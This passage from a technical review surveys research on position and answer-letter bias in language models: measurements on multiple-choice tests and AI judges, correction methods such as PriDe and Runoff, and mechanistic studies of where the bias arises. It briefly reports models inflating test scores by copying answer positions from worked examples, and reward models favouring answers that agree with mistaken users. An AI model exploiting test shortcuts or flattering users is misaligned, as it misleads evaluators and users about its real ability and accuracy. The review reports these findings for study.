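This depends on asking in both orders. If the same texts always come first, position bias does not average out as random noise would, as Gondara and colleagues showed with a fixed list. Brocai and Becker avoid the problem by recording a tie when the verdict changes with the order. They claim that the overall size of the bias is a poor guide to how well a judge ranks, but not that the bias is harmless.

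Close pairs matter more to someone comparing the best few models on a leaderboard, where all the gaps are small. They also matter to a developer who uses a judge to select training data from several answers by one model, a situation that SAGE's hard set imitates. A wrong choice between two nearly equal answers does little harm, but a judge may treat answers as close when people see a clear difference. In the quarter of school-text pairs that teachers rated furthest apart, Gemma 3 4B changed its choice on 54 percent of pairs when the order was reversed.

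## Answer letters and list positions in multiple-choice questions

Position can affect a model's answer to a multiple-choice question even though only one option is right, because the preference term $q$ comes from the model's scores, not from the answer key. A model that never learned when a treaty was signed may score 1648 and 1658 equally, which makes the question a tie for that model. A model may also rule out two of four options and score the other two about equally.

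With any number of options, the additive model scores each option as its own $q$ plus the $b$ of its slot. Reordering the options changes the answer when the difference in $b$ between two slots exceeds the best option's lead in $q$. Order should therefore matter most when the leading options are close in $q$. Pouya Pezeshkpour and Estevam Hruschka conjectured in 2023 that models are sensitive to order when unsure between their top two or three choices. They had found accuracy gaps of roughly 13 to 75 percent between different orders of the same options, according to *Bits or permutations?* (2026).

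Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, looked for this pattern in 41 open-weight models and 12 sets of questions. They asked each question in every rotation of its options, repeatedly moving the last option to the top until the original order returned. A question counts as flipped if the model did not choose the same option every time. In about 85 percent of pairs of one flipped and one unflipped question, the flipped question had the smaller gap between its two most probable options. The figure was still 76 percent among questions that the model got wrong in every order. So flips depend on how close the most probable options are, and not only on whether the model can answer the question correctly.

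One of their examples, however, has a clear answer. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini was asked whether a radiator gives off heat, light, solar or electrical energy. It answered A in all four rotations, so it was right only when heat was option A. In the other three, heat got 32 to 44 percent of the probability, the wrong option at A got almost all the rest, and each other wrong option got 1 percent or less. Among the options not at A, the model therefore favoured heat over each alternative by more than 40 to 1. The bias toward A outweighed even that preference, so this is preference distortion on a question that the model could answer.

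### Letter or place

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, a different team from the one behind MT-Bench, tried to separate label bias from position bias in 20 models. They first measured how much moving the right answers changed scores on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Meta's LLaMA 30B scored 53.1 percent with the original order, 68.2 percent when every right answer was at A, and 41.2 percent when every right answer was at D. With all the right answers at A, it beat GPT-3.5 Turbo, which normally led it by 14 points.

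In one experiment, they shuffled the letters, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Any letter could then stand in any place, and a pure position bias would no longer favour particular letters. In another, they removed the letters and had the model choose the text of an option, which leaves only position bias. They measured how often the model was right when the correct answer carried each letter, or stood in each place, and took the standard deviation of those rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave these results on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions:

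| Format | MMLU spread (points) | MMLU accuracy | ARC spread (points) | ARC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in order | 5.5 | 67.2% | 3.3 | 84.3% |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% | 3.7 | 80.3% |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7% | 0.6 | 84.9% |

Shuffling the letters barely changed the spread, while removing them nearly eliminated it. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues concluded that label bias was a main cause of the effect, and that position bias was weaker and less regular. However, LLaMA 30B and Falcon 40B still had a pronounced bias without letters. For two Llama 2 models, the bias grew slightly on MMLU and ARC when the letters were removed, perhaps because the label and position biases had been offsetting each other.

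Removing the letters also changed how the models answered. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out a whole option, and for the open models the experimenters compared the probabilities of the option texts. Some of the improvement may come from that change. Shuffling the letters avoids this problem, but it makes the question look strange and lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by three to four points.

Many later tests keep A first, so their results can't separate a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) moved the right answers to different positions on 899 questions from Chilean teacher exams and found that some models avoid D. The favoured letter also varied between models in the 2023 study, which they describe as showing a preference for A. In that study, GPT-3.5 Turbo did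 best when the right answer was at C and worst when it was at D, while an instruction-tuned Falcon model did best when it was at D.

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* has the same limitation but covers newer models. When the models answered MMLU questions directly, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst answer positions was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. A model with a small gap in English can have a large one in another language. When prompted to think step by step, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

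Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Overwhelmed by Choice* by giving models between 5 and 640 numbered options. Most of the models strongly favoured options near the top of the list. When Llama 3.1 8B chose among 160 diagnoses for a hospital patient, 81 percent of its answers came from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly. Lin and colleagues then reversed the numbering, so that the first options had the highest numbers. A preference for low numbers would have moved the model's choices to the bottom of the list, but they stayed near the top on this task and two others.

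Buchanan and Foster's check with random labels also suggested that the bias comes from an option's position rather than its letter. This does not refute the 2023 result, because choosing one of 160 numbers is a different task from choosing one of four letters, and the studies used different models. None of these later studies repeats the shuffled-letter experiment on current models with four options, so letters may still matter, although the better evidence on recent models favours position.

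Worked examples in the prompt can also bias a model toward an answer position. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, wrote 1,000 questions from random words, each with four random answers, one of them arbitrarily marked as correct. Guessing should give 25 percent. But when the prompt included five solved examples with the marked answer in the same position as in the question, all 13 models averaged at least 40 percent, and some had medians above 95 percent. A model could score well by copying the position, and some models explicitly reasoned this way. That is arguably sensible when there is no other clue, but it can inflate scores on real tests. Replacing the letters with identical dashes and asking for the full answer text lowered the models' median scores by 12.5 to 52 points, in several cases to nearly 25 percent.

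### Estimating the pull and dividing it out

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues also proposed a correction, PriDe, which does not need to know whether the pull comes from the letter or the place. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to a prior for that letter multiplied by the model's real belief in the option beside it. In logarithms, this is the additive model:

$$\log P_s(i) = b_i + q_{o(i,s)} - c_s$$

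Here $P_s(i)$ is the probability of letter $i$ in rotation $s$, $o(i,s)$ is the option at that letter, and $c_s$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Across all the rotations, each letter is paired with every option exactly once. When we average the equation over the rotations, the terms other than $b_i$ therefore add the same amount to every letter's average, and the averages differ only by the differences between the $b_i$. Applying softmax to these averages gives the prior.

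Rotating the options in every question would take a lot of compute, so PriDe does it for a small sample, such as 5 percent of the test, and averages the priors. For every other question, it runs the model once and divides each letter's probability by that letter's average prior. In the earlier example with $q = 0.4$ and $b = 1.0$, the prior is 73 percent for the first letter and 27 percent for the second. The model gives $x$ 80 percent when it comes first. Dividing 80 by 73 and 20 by 27, then rescaling, gives $x$ 60 percent, the same as the preference alone.

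The answers PriDe changed were usually ones the model had been unsure of, and the new answer was usually one of the model's top two choices. This is consistent with the prior determining the answer mainly on close questions. The estimated priors carried over reasonably well from one subject to another, although accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different.

However, PriDe removes the lean towards a letter much better than it removes flips. Ok and colleagues explain how the two are related. If a model sticks to one option through all the rotations, its answers land once on each letter. Only questions that flip can make the letter counts uneven, so

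$$\text{spread of letter counts} = \text{share of questions that flip} \times \text{unevenness of their answers}$$

On questions with at least three options, PriDe reduced the accuracy gap between the best and worst letters from 16.7 to 9.6 points. It stopped the answers to 3.5 percent of questions from flipping but made the answers to another 2.7 percent start flipping. One likely reason is that PriDe subtracts the same prior from every question, while the bias can vary between questions, as it did between good and poor résumés. Ok and colleagues did not separate this effect from errors in estimating the prior.

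They had more success against flips by asking each question with its options in a given order and in reverse, then multiplying each option's two probabilities. This removed about a third of the flips and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. But the share of questions to which a model gave the same wrong answer every time rose by 6.2 points, so an answer that no longer changes with the order may still be wrong.

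### A measure of certainty without an order

Knowing how sure a model is before it sees a list helps show when order matters. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, measured this for single-pass decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer at once without writing any text. Developers use these models for quick decisions, such as which tool should handle a request. The order of the tools is often arbitrary and depends on how someone registered them, but changing that list can change the decision.

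Huang and colleagues turned Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B into such models by reading the probabilities of the option letters. In separate tasks, the models sorted bank customers' messages into 20 categories and posts into 20 newsgroups. For Qwen, shuffling two options changed about 5 percent of answers on each task. Shuffling all 20 changed 17.0 percent of answers on the bank messages and 18.7 percent on the newsgroup posts.

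They then showed the model one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. A customer might complain about the exchange rate on a foreign purchase, for instance, and the model would have to say whether "card payment wrong exchange rate" was the right category. This gives each option $o$ a score, which softmax converts into a share:

$$f(o) = \log \frac{P(\text{yes} \mid o)}{P(\text{no} \mid o)}, \qquad \pi(o) = \frac{\exp f(o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp f(o')}$$

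The model never sees two options together, so their order cannot affect $\pi$. The largest value of $\pi$ measures the model's certainty. For Qwen with 20 options, shuffling changed more than a third of answers when certainty was below 0.8, 30 percent between 0.8 and 0.9, about 17 percent between 0.9 and 0.999, and 7 percent at 0.999 or above. Adding options made Qwen less certain, which helps explain why shuffling then changed its answers more often. The share of questions with certainty below 0.9 rose from 7 percent with two options to 24 percent with 20.

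When Qwen saw the whole list, the probability it assigned to its answer averaged 93 percent in the least certain group and 99.5 percent in the most certain one. A developer who saw only these figures would have almost no warning that some answers were unsafe.

For both models on both tasks, at least one of the two answers, before or after the shuffle, was among the three options with the highest $\pi$ in more than 90 percent of flips. This criterion is easy to meet because a model usually chooses an option with a high $\pi$. Both answers were in the top three in 43 percent of Qwen's flips on the bank messages and in 70 to 80 percent of flips for the other three combinations of model and task.

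This supports the idea that order mainly decides close questions, but about half of Qwen's changed answers were on questions where one option held at least nine tenths of $\pi$. Across the two tasks, 142 of Qwen's 600 questions had a certainty below 0.9, and the shuffle changed the answers to 38.0 percent of them, or about 54. It changed the answers to 11.6 percent of the other 458, or about 53. About one in six of all the changes happened on questions where one option held at least 99.9 percent of $\pi$.

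If order only broke ties, answers should not flip at that level of certainty. However, models are less accurate when they are shown options one at a time. Choosing the option with the highest $\pi$ gave 63.3 percent accuracy, averaged over both models and five sets of questions, compared with 69.0 percent when the models also compared the leading options. An option may seem certainly right until it is compared with a better one, so some of these questions may be closer than $\pi$ suggests.

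### The effect of neighbouring options

Huang and colleagues also shuffled parts of the list separately. Qwen changed 14.0 percent of its answers when they shuffled only the top three options among themselves, 15.3 percent when they shuffled only the other 17, and 17.8 percent when they shuffled all 20. Gemma also changed the most answers after the full shuffle, at 11.0 percent, compared with 7.2 percent for the top three and 6.0 percent for the other 17.

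The result for the other 17 is surprising because the leading options kept their letters and places. If each slot had a fixed $b$, rearranging options that the model had practically ruled out should hardly have changed anything. So some of what is measured as position bias in a shuffle test comes from which options surround the leading ones, and the additive model has no term for that.

It also explains why a popular remedy is incomplete. Cyclic averaging asks the question once for each of the $K$ rotations and averages the log-probabilities of each option:

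$$\log P(o) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{s=1}^{K} \log P_s(o) + \text{constant}$$

Across the rotations, every option occupies every slot once, so a fixed $b$ for each slot would cancel. But rotation preserves the options' circular order. If the list starts as a, b, c, d, b comes right after a in every rotation except the one that begins with b. A list that starts as a, c, b, d has a different circular order, so its average can favour a different option. The 24 orders of four options form six circular orders with four rotations each. With 20 options there are more than $10^{17}$ circular orders, so a shuffle almost always produces a new one.

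AnyJev, a method for single-pass decisions, uses cyclic averaging. According to *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), its developers also divided out a prior for the labels, and the flip rate fell from 33 percent to 14 and 18 percent on two tasks with 20 options. In tests by Huang and colleagues, averaging cut Qwen's flips from 17.0 to 10.3 percent on the bank messages and from 18.7 to 11.3 percent on the newsgroups. With two options, the rotations cover every possible order, and flips fell to one or two questions in 300.

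### Runoff

Huang and colleagues propose a method called Runoff, named after runoff elections. It first calculates $\pi$ by scoring each option alone, then keeps the smallest group of top options that together hold at least 99 percent of $\pi$, with a minimum of three. It lists these options from highest to lowest $\pi$, has the model choose among them in every rotation of that list, and averages the log-probabilities.

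Runoff's scores do not depend on the original order of the options, and they determine which candidates remain and how they are listed. The ruled-out options are removed, so they cannot interfere. Shuffling the options therefore cannot change the result, provided that the model answers identical requests identically and no two options tie exactly on $\pi$. The model can still be sensitive to order, and a candidate's neighbours can still influence the choice, but $\pi$ now determines which candidates are neighbours.

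The table gives average accuracy over five sets of questions with 3 to 20 options, followed by the share of answers that a shuffle changed.

| Model | One listing | Cyclic averaging | Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% / 22.8% | 66.8% / 11.6% | 65.8% / 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 73.0% / 14.4% | 73.8% / 7.1% | 72.2% / 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 75.4% / 13.2% | 77.2% / 6.6% | 77.0% / 0% |
| Mercury Decide | 76.7% / 9.8% | 78.4% / 5.4% | 78.5% / 1.4% |
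| Jev 1.13 | 80.6% / 5.3% | 81.5% / 2.2% | 81.5% / 0.9% |

Mercury Decide and Jev can return different probabilities for identical requests, which accounts for the flips that remain. Huang and colleagues also tested five open models trained specifically for such decisions, and a shuffle still changed between 12.3 and 30.6 percent of their answers. On the bank messages, it changed 11.7 percent of Torchcast 12B's answers and 7.0 percent of Kev 9B's, although both models had trained on the collection that contains those messages.

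Both stages of Runoff contribute. Asking about the candidates once, in order of $\pi$, also gives repeatable answers, but accuracy falls from 69.0 to 67.3 percent, probably because any position bias then helps or hurts the same candidate every time. Asking once in the original order gives 68.3 percent accuracy, but answers again flip on 15.8 percent of questions.

Runoff also takes less computation than cyclic averaging when the list is long. For 20 options, averaging processes 20 lists of 20, while Runoff scores 20 options and then compares about four. On the bank messages, Qwen took 77 milliseconds with Runoff and 308 with averaging. With three to six options, Runoff was slightly slower.

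Runoff's main weakness is on questions that need reasoning, where its first stage more often discards the right answer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, Runoff trailed cyclic averaging by 1.5 points with Qwen and 3.1 with Gemma. Huang and colleagues also tested Runoff in an agent that operates a computer. With Runoff, the agent solved 27 of 316 tasks instead of 21 using one model, and 14 instead of 9 using another. They ran each setting only once, so these gains could be partly luck.

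### Why easy tests can hide the bias

A model that knows every answer leaves little for position to settle, so an easy test can make a biased model look unbiased. Part of this is arithmetic. A question that flips must have produced at least one wrong answer, because the model cannot choose the right option every time and also change its choice. With $K$ options and an average accuracy of $A$ over all the rotations, Ok and colleagues show that

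$$\text{share of questions that flip} \leq K(1 - A)$$

A model with 98 percent accuracy on four-option questions can flip on at most 8 percent of them, however strongly it favours a slot when unsure. At 75 percent accuracy or below, the formula sets no limit, but less accurate models in that range still flipped more, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between accuracy and flips.

In *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, Tamba (2026) tested four commercial models on questions from five MMLU subjects, with the answer options in every possible order, for a total of 24,000 requests. Position bias was statistically detectable only where a model's accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 percent. Tamba concludes that when a leading model shows no bias on MMLU, the bias can't be measured there, so the result doesn't show that it is absent. The lower limit probably has another cause. Ok and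 colleagues found that reordering the options changes a model's answers more often as accuracy falls, so a weak model's answers still depend on order even if they don't clearly favor one position.

In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the answer choices on the law school admission test changed between 0.5 and 6.2 percent of the answers of leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and 25 to 30 percent of those of small models. The study attributes the small models' changes to randomness because they gained about as many right answers as they lost. But a model with a strong position bias would show the same balance if the right answers were spread evenly across positions before and after the shuffle. The study also found no uneven use of the answer letters, which is better evidence against a consistent position bias but doesn't rule out biases that differ from question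 to question.

Repeating a question with the options in the same order gives a better estimate of how much a model's answers vary at random. Ok and colleagues did this for three OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer on 1.7 percent of questions when they repeated them unchanged and on 1.6 percent when they reordered the options. For GPT-5.6 Terra the figures were 6.2 and 6.7 percent. Only GPT-6 Luna changed clearly more answers after reordering (21.0 percent) than after repetition (16.8 percent).

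Huang and colleagues, by contrast, report that Luna answered repeated requests identically. The two teams formatted their questions differently, which may explain the discrepancy. In Huang and colleagues' data, shuffling the options changed 5.9 percent of Luna's answers on the bank messages, where it was right 85.5 percent of the time, and 27.7 percent on MMLU-Pro, where it was right 61.8 percent of the time. The bank messages had twice as many options, so the difficulty of the questions evidently mattered more here than the number of options.

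## Where in the network the pull of a position arises

The additive model splits a language model's log-odds into a preference term $q$ and a positional term $b$, but these terms need not correspond to separate parts of the network. If they do, an experimenter should be able to find the part that produces $b$ and switch it off without changing $q$.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, studied how models answer multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately trivial. One prompt contains "Corn is yellow", then asks what colour corn is and lists yellow, grey, blue and pink as options A to D. The model has to find the right option and then produce the letter beside it, and position can interfere with either step.

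### What a transformer computes

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Llama 3.1 8B and the Allen Institute's Olmo 7B both have 32 layers. In each layer, several attention heads (32 in these two models) first move information between tokens. Each head gives every available token a weight and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately.

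Both steps add their output to the existing vector. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the end of the prompt with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, which gives the scores for A, B, C and D. The gap between two letters is therefore roughly a sum of contributions from all the heads and feed-forward layers. (It is only roughly a sum because the network rescales the final vector before scoring it.)

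With two options, we can split each component's contribution by swapping them, just as we split the total:

$$q = \sum_c q_c, \qquad b = \sum_c b_c$$

A head that always adds 0.5 to the score of A has $b_c = 0.5$ and $q_c = 0$, while a head that adds 0.5 to whichever letter stands beside "yellow" has $q_c = 0.5$ and $b_c = 0$. These sums include only each component's direct contribution to the letter scores. Each component also changes the input to every later layer, so removing it can have effects that the sums do not include.

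### Reading the options in order

A causal mask stops each token in these models from attending to later tokens. Developers use it so that the model learns to predict the next word without seeing it. In the corn question, the vector for "grey" can use information from "yellow", but not the reverse. The options therefore differ in how much context they have before the model compares them, and only the tokens after the list can use information from all four.

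In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the causal mask favours early text more with each layer. Suppose that every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the second token is an equal mix of the first two tokens, and the third is an equal mix of all three. The second layer averages these mixtures, so the third token's content now comes 61 percent from the first token, 28 percent from the second and 11 percent from itself. After three layers, the shares are 79, 18 and 4 percent.

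The theorem covers uneven attention too. The share that comes from token $j$, for any token after the first, is at most

$$C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\bigr)^t$$

where $t$ grows with the number of layers and $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. This limit shrinks towards zero with depth, and it shrinks faster for later tokens.

Models also encode the distance between tokens, and this usually favours recent text. In one such scheme, each layer reduces attention by a factor of $e^{-m}$ for every token of distance. Wu and colleagues show that after many layers the influence of a token at distance $x$ is proportional to

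$$\binom{t+x}{x}\,e^{-mx}$$

which is largest near $x = t/(e^m-1)$. If $m$ is 0.1, the most influential token lies about 95 tokens back when $t$ is 10 and about 285 tokens back when $t$ is 30. The rotary encoding in Llama and Qwen models has a similar but weaker effect. The same architecture can therefore favour early or late text, depending on its depth and how fast attention decays.

To test the theory, Wu and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of eight items, each followed by a label. The network had to find the item that matched a final item and return its label. The position of the match was random in training. In the test, two identical items appeared in different positions with different labels, so their content gave no basis for choosing between them. The networks still favoured the earlier item, and adding layers strengthened this preference under every encoding they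 tried. This shows that the architecture can produce a position bias even when the training data has none.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. The networks in the proof consist only of attention and replace each token's vector in every layer, whereas a language model adds to the vector and so preserves more of each token's own content. The bias in the theorem is also toward the first token of the whole prompt, which usually belongs to the instructions and not to option A. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) relates the same mask to attention sinks, in which the first few tokens receive disproportionate attention. A sink at the start of the instructions gives option A no obvious advantage.

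Greater influence also differs from a preference for one position, because it should help a good first option and hurt a poor one. Yin and colleagues saw this pattern in their quality tiers, but neither they nor Wu and colleagues tested whether attention explains it.

### From the favoured option to its letter

Wiegreffe and colleagues traced the next steps by activation patching, which copies part of the network's internal state from one run into another. They ran the same question twice, first with the right answer at A and then with it at B. They then repeated the first run, but after a chosen layer they replaced the vector at the end of the prompt with the one from the second run. If the model then answered B, the vector already contained the choice at that layer.

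In Olmo 7B, a single attention head at layer 24 made the decisive change. Later layers carried the choice forward and raised one letter's score, with the largest increases at layers 26 and 29. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer had a noticeable effect on any letter's score. The feed-forward layers raised the scores of all four letters together, so the differences between letters came mostly from the attention heads.

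Another comparison kept the right answer in the same position but changed the labels from letters to the numbers 1 to 4. This time the decisive layer was 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the chosen option and layer 29 encodes its label. If so, a position bias could enter by layer 24, and a label bias could enter later, when Olmo converts the position into a letter.

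Some results show familiar letters interfering in late layers. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, and switched to the labels actually used only at layer 29. Qwen 2.5 1.5B did the same and switched at layer 23. With ordinary labels, Qwen also leaned towards A at layer 20, whichever answer was correct, though this had mostly disappeared by layer 22. Wiegreffe and colleagues think this may come from how often the token "A" appears in text.

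A 2023 study by Tom Lieberum and colleagues examined Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They found attention heads that attend to the answer letters and promote the right one according to its place in the sequence of letters. These heads worked less reliably with symbols other than A to D, so Chinchilla seems not to fully separate an answer's place from its letter.

These experiments cannot show where in the network a position bias determines the answer, because Wiegreffe and colleagues analysed only questions that the model answered correctly in both versions. On those questions, the model's preference for the correct answer outweighed any positional pull, and none of them offered a choice between equally good options.

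### Components that favour a letter regardless of the answer

In *UniBias*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of the bias inside Llama 2 7B. A feed-forward layer adds up a set of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the input. Comparing a fixed vector with the stored vectors for the letters shows which letter it promotes, even without a prompt. On ARC's science questions, these vectors together favoured A. They also found an attention head that favoured the first option whatever the right answer was, even when they reordered the options. The first option is usually A, so the vectors' label bias and the head's position bias reinforce each other.

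UniBias masks components that affect the answer letters, favour some letters over others, and make a contribution that barely varies between questions. The last condition is the most important because a component that contributes the same amount to every question cannot carry information about which option is right, so its $q_c$ should be close to zero.

Masking the biased heads alone produced nearly all of the improvement in accuracy. On the science questions, it raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 51.9 to 53.0 percent, while masking only the biased feed-forward vectors brought no improvement. On MMLU, the model's accuracy rose from 41.7 to 44.7 percent with the heads masked and to 42.6 percent with the vectors masked. For the larger Llama 2 13B, the full method raised accuracy by only 0.3 points on the science questions and by almost nothing on MMLU.

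Ruizhe Li and Yanjun Gao substantially reduced the bias in the much smaller GPT-2, which favours A, by changing a single feed-forward vector, according to Wiegreffe and colleagues. The bias in larger models probably does not have such a simple cause.

Measuring a component's direct effect on the answer letters can also misidentify where the bias arises. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) ranked the components of 41 open-weight judges by their direct effect on the verdict and by how much the verdict changed when each was disabled. The two rankings correlated at only 0.31. Direct effects peaked around layer 30, but disabling components changed the verdict most around layer 18. About 82 percent of the biased effect passed through later components, more of it through feed-forward layers than attention heads. UniBias selects components by their direct effect, so it may miss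 much of what causes the bias.

### Removing the bias without the preference

To test whether $b$ has a separate mechanism, an experimenter has to measure how an intervention changes the ranking by content as well as the position bias, because the intervention may weaken both. In the earlier example, a model with $q = 0.4$ and $b = 1.0$ picks the same slot in both orders at temperature zero. Halving both terms cuts the position bias by 50 percent, but the model still picks the same slot in both orders. If the intervention reduces $b$ to 0.3 and leaves $q$ at 0.4, the model picks its preferred option both times.

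*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring both. It studied five reward models, which are networks that developers use to train chatbots by scoring one answer at a time. All five gave different scores depending on the right answer's position in a list, with gaps of 2 to 28 percent between positions. The table compares the paper's intervention with the two from *UniBias* and *Opening LLM Judges*.

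| Study | Intervention | Position effect | Ranking by content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Mask biased heads and vectors in Llama 2 7B | No separate figure | Accuracy up 1.2 and 3.1 points |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram | Disable the main position heads in 41 judges | 33 to 54% smaller | No figure for these heads |
| Fein and colleagues | Remove one direction from five reward models | Significantly smaller in three | Accuracy down from 70.1 to 69.3% |

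Fein and colleagues took the average final vector for two contrasting sets of examples and used the difference between the averages as a direction $p$, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from every final vector $h$:

$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot h$, as it is in most reward models, the new reward is

$$r' = r - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

The intervention therefore subtracts a term from the score, which is the appropriate correction if the effect of position adds to that of quality. Unlike PriDe's fixed prior for each letter, this term can vary with the text, so it can adjust to a bias that differs between questions.

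The accuracy figures come from RewardBench 2. A loss of 0.8 points suggests that the models kept most of their ability to rank by content. The statistical test ruled out a loss of five points, which is a generous margin because the five best models on that leaderboard are only about five points apart. The average also includes the two models whose position bias did not fall significantly.

The same method failed on another bias, which strengthens the case. Reward models tend to favour answers that agree with the user, and Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or accepting some other drawback. Removing a direction can evidently damage useful information, so the small loss for position was not guaranteed.

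The judges provide broader evidence about the bias but weaker evidence about the ranking. Disabling the heads that Mukherjee and Sitaram chose on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51 percent on others, while disabling random heads reduced it by only about 3 percent. The comparison with random heads matters because in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026), a study of social bias in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, disabling the supposedly biased heads did not reduce unfair answers any more than disabling random heads from the same layers.

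The position heads pass that check, but around half of the bias remains without them. Mukherjee and Sitaram report that removing a direction for answer length leaves the judges' agreement with people unchanged. They give no such result for the position heads, so part of the reduction in bias could also come from weakening the judges' preferences.

Researchers have separate evidence that a judge's network contains an assessment of quality that its verdict does not reflect. On LLMBar, a benchmark where the superficially better answer is the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels 45.6 percent of the time. A small classifier given the judges' internal vectors agreed 84.6 percent of the time. After the researchers removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the classifier still agreed 68.6 percent of the time, compared with 50.7 percent when trained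 on shuffled labels.

Position bias does not explain this gap, because the 45.6 percent already averages over both orders. Mukherjee and Sitaram also stress that a classifier may be able to extract an assessment that the judge did not use.

A stronger test would create a position bias as well as remove it. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) created and removed seven other biases, including those towards longer answers and answers from a prestigious source. Adding a direction to the judge's internal vectors reproduced the biased scores on clean answers, and subtracting it restored normal scores on biased ones. The judges scored one answer at a time, so the experiments could not test position bias.

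The three interventions in the table also used questions with a right or better answer, not ties. Buchanan and Foster did even out Llama 3.1 8B's choices between identical investments, but by fine-tuning, which does not show where in the network the bias was. One could disable the position heads and repeat Buchanan and Foster's identical pairs. If those heads supply most of $b$, the model should choose the two letters about equally often, while its preferences between different investments should stay the same.

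### Possible origins in training

A model has to learn to connect options with letters. Wiegreffe and colleagues followed the base version of Olmo 7B through training and found that its accuracy on the colour questions rose from near chance to near 100 percent between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. The gaps between the letters' scores were still small then and grew with further training. On harder questions, the gaps remained small at the end of training, including on questions that the model answered correctly. When the content of the options separates the scores so little, a modest constant preference for one letter can decide the answer.

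The most obvious source of a preference for certain option letters is training data in which those letters are right more often than others. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues considered this explanation in 2023 but found no consistent pattern among models of different sizes trained on the same data, such as the four original LLaMA models. They suspect the preference comes from a complicated interaction between the data, its order, the model's size and the training settings. Their finding is evidence that models don't simply copy letter frequencies, though the data may still play a role.

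Language models may now be adding to the imbalance. For *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten models write multiple-choice questions. Llama models tended to put the right answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Almost all the models used D too rarely. If developers train new models on such questions without shuffling the options, the correct answers in the training data will be unevenly spread across the letters. Tang and colleagues did not train a model on the questions, so any effect on a new model's answers is conjecture.

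In experiments, a model's internal vectors partly predicted the position of the right answer before the model had written any of the options. One test used 200 questions for which Llama 3.2 3B would have put the answer at A. Adding a direction associated with B to the vectors while the model was still processing the question moved the answer to B in more than 22 percent of cases in the best layer. The network's representation of the answer's position therefore affects where the answer goes, at least when the model writes questions.

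Nowak and colleagues showed that an uneven mix of answer letters within a single prompt can also bias a model. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, adding five solved examples to the prompt widened Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy gap between answer positions from 15.3 to 56.9 points, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 1.6 to 10.1. A possible cause, according to the study, is that the right answers in the examples were unevenly spread across positions. But the same examples narrowed Qwen3-32B's gap from 7.8 to 3.4 points.

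The clearest evidence that training data can cause position bias comes from another experiment by Wu and colleagues, who trained small two-layer networks on sequences where the matching item was always first or last. Networks with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the first position. Those with a position encoding learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle. This pattern did not appear when the training data had no positional bias, so the favoured positions depended on both the data and the architecture.

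Preference data, in which people or models have marked the better of two answers, is another possible source. A judge model trained on pairs where the better answer usually comes first could learn to favour the first slot. Ordinary reward models score each answer separately, so the order of the pairs cannot explain their bias. It must come from another source, such as the language model they started from or lists inside the texts they trained on. Fein and colleagues suggest that chatbots may acquire position bias when they train against flawed reward models, but they did not measure how much of the bias passes from the reward model to the chatbot.

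## Answering at once, reasoning first, and being allowed to declare a tie

A model that answers at once can use only its first comparison of the options. If it writes out its reasoning first, it may find an error in one of two answers that seemed tied, making the other clearly better. In the additive model, the preference term $q$ grows and the positional term $b$ matters less. But the language model still reads the options in a particular order, so its reasoning may start by favoring an option because of its position and then justify that preference. If the question allows it, the model can also call the options equal, which should reduce the effect of position on its answer.

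### Single-pass models and judges on the same prompts

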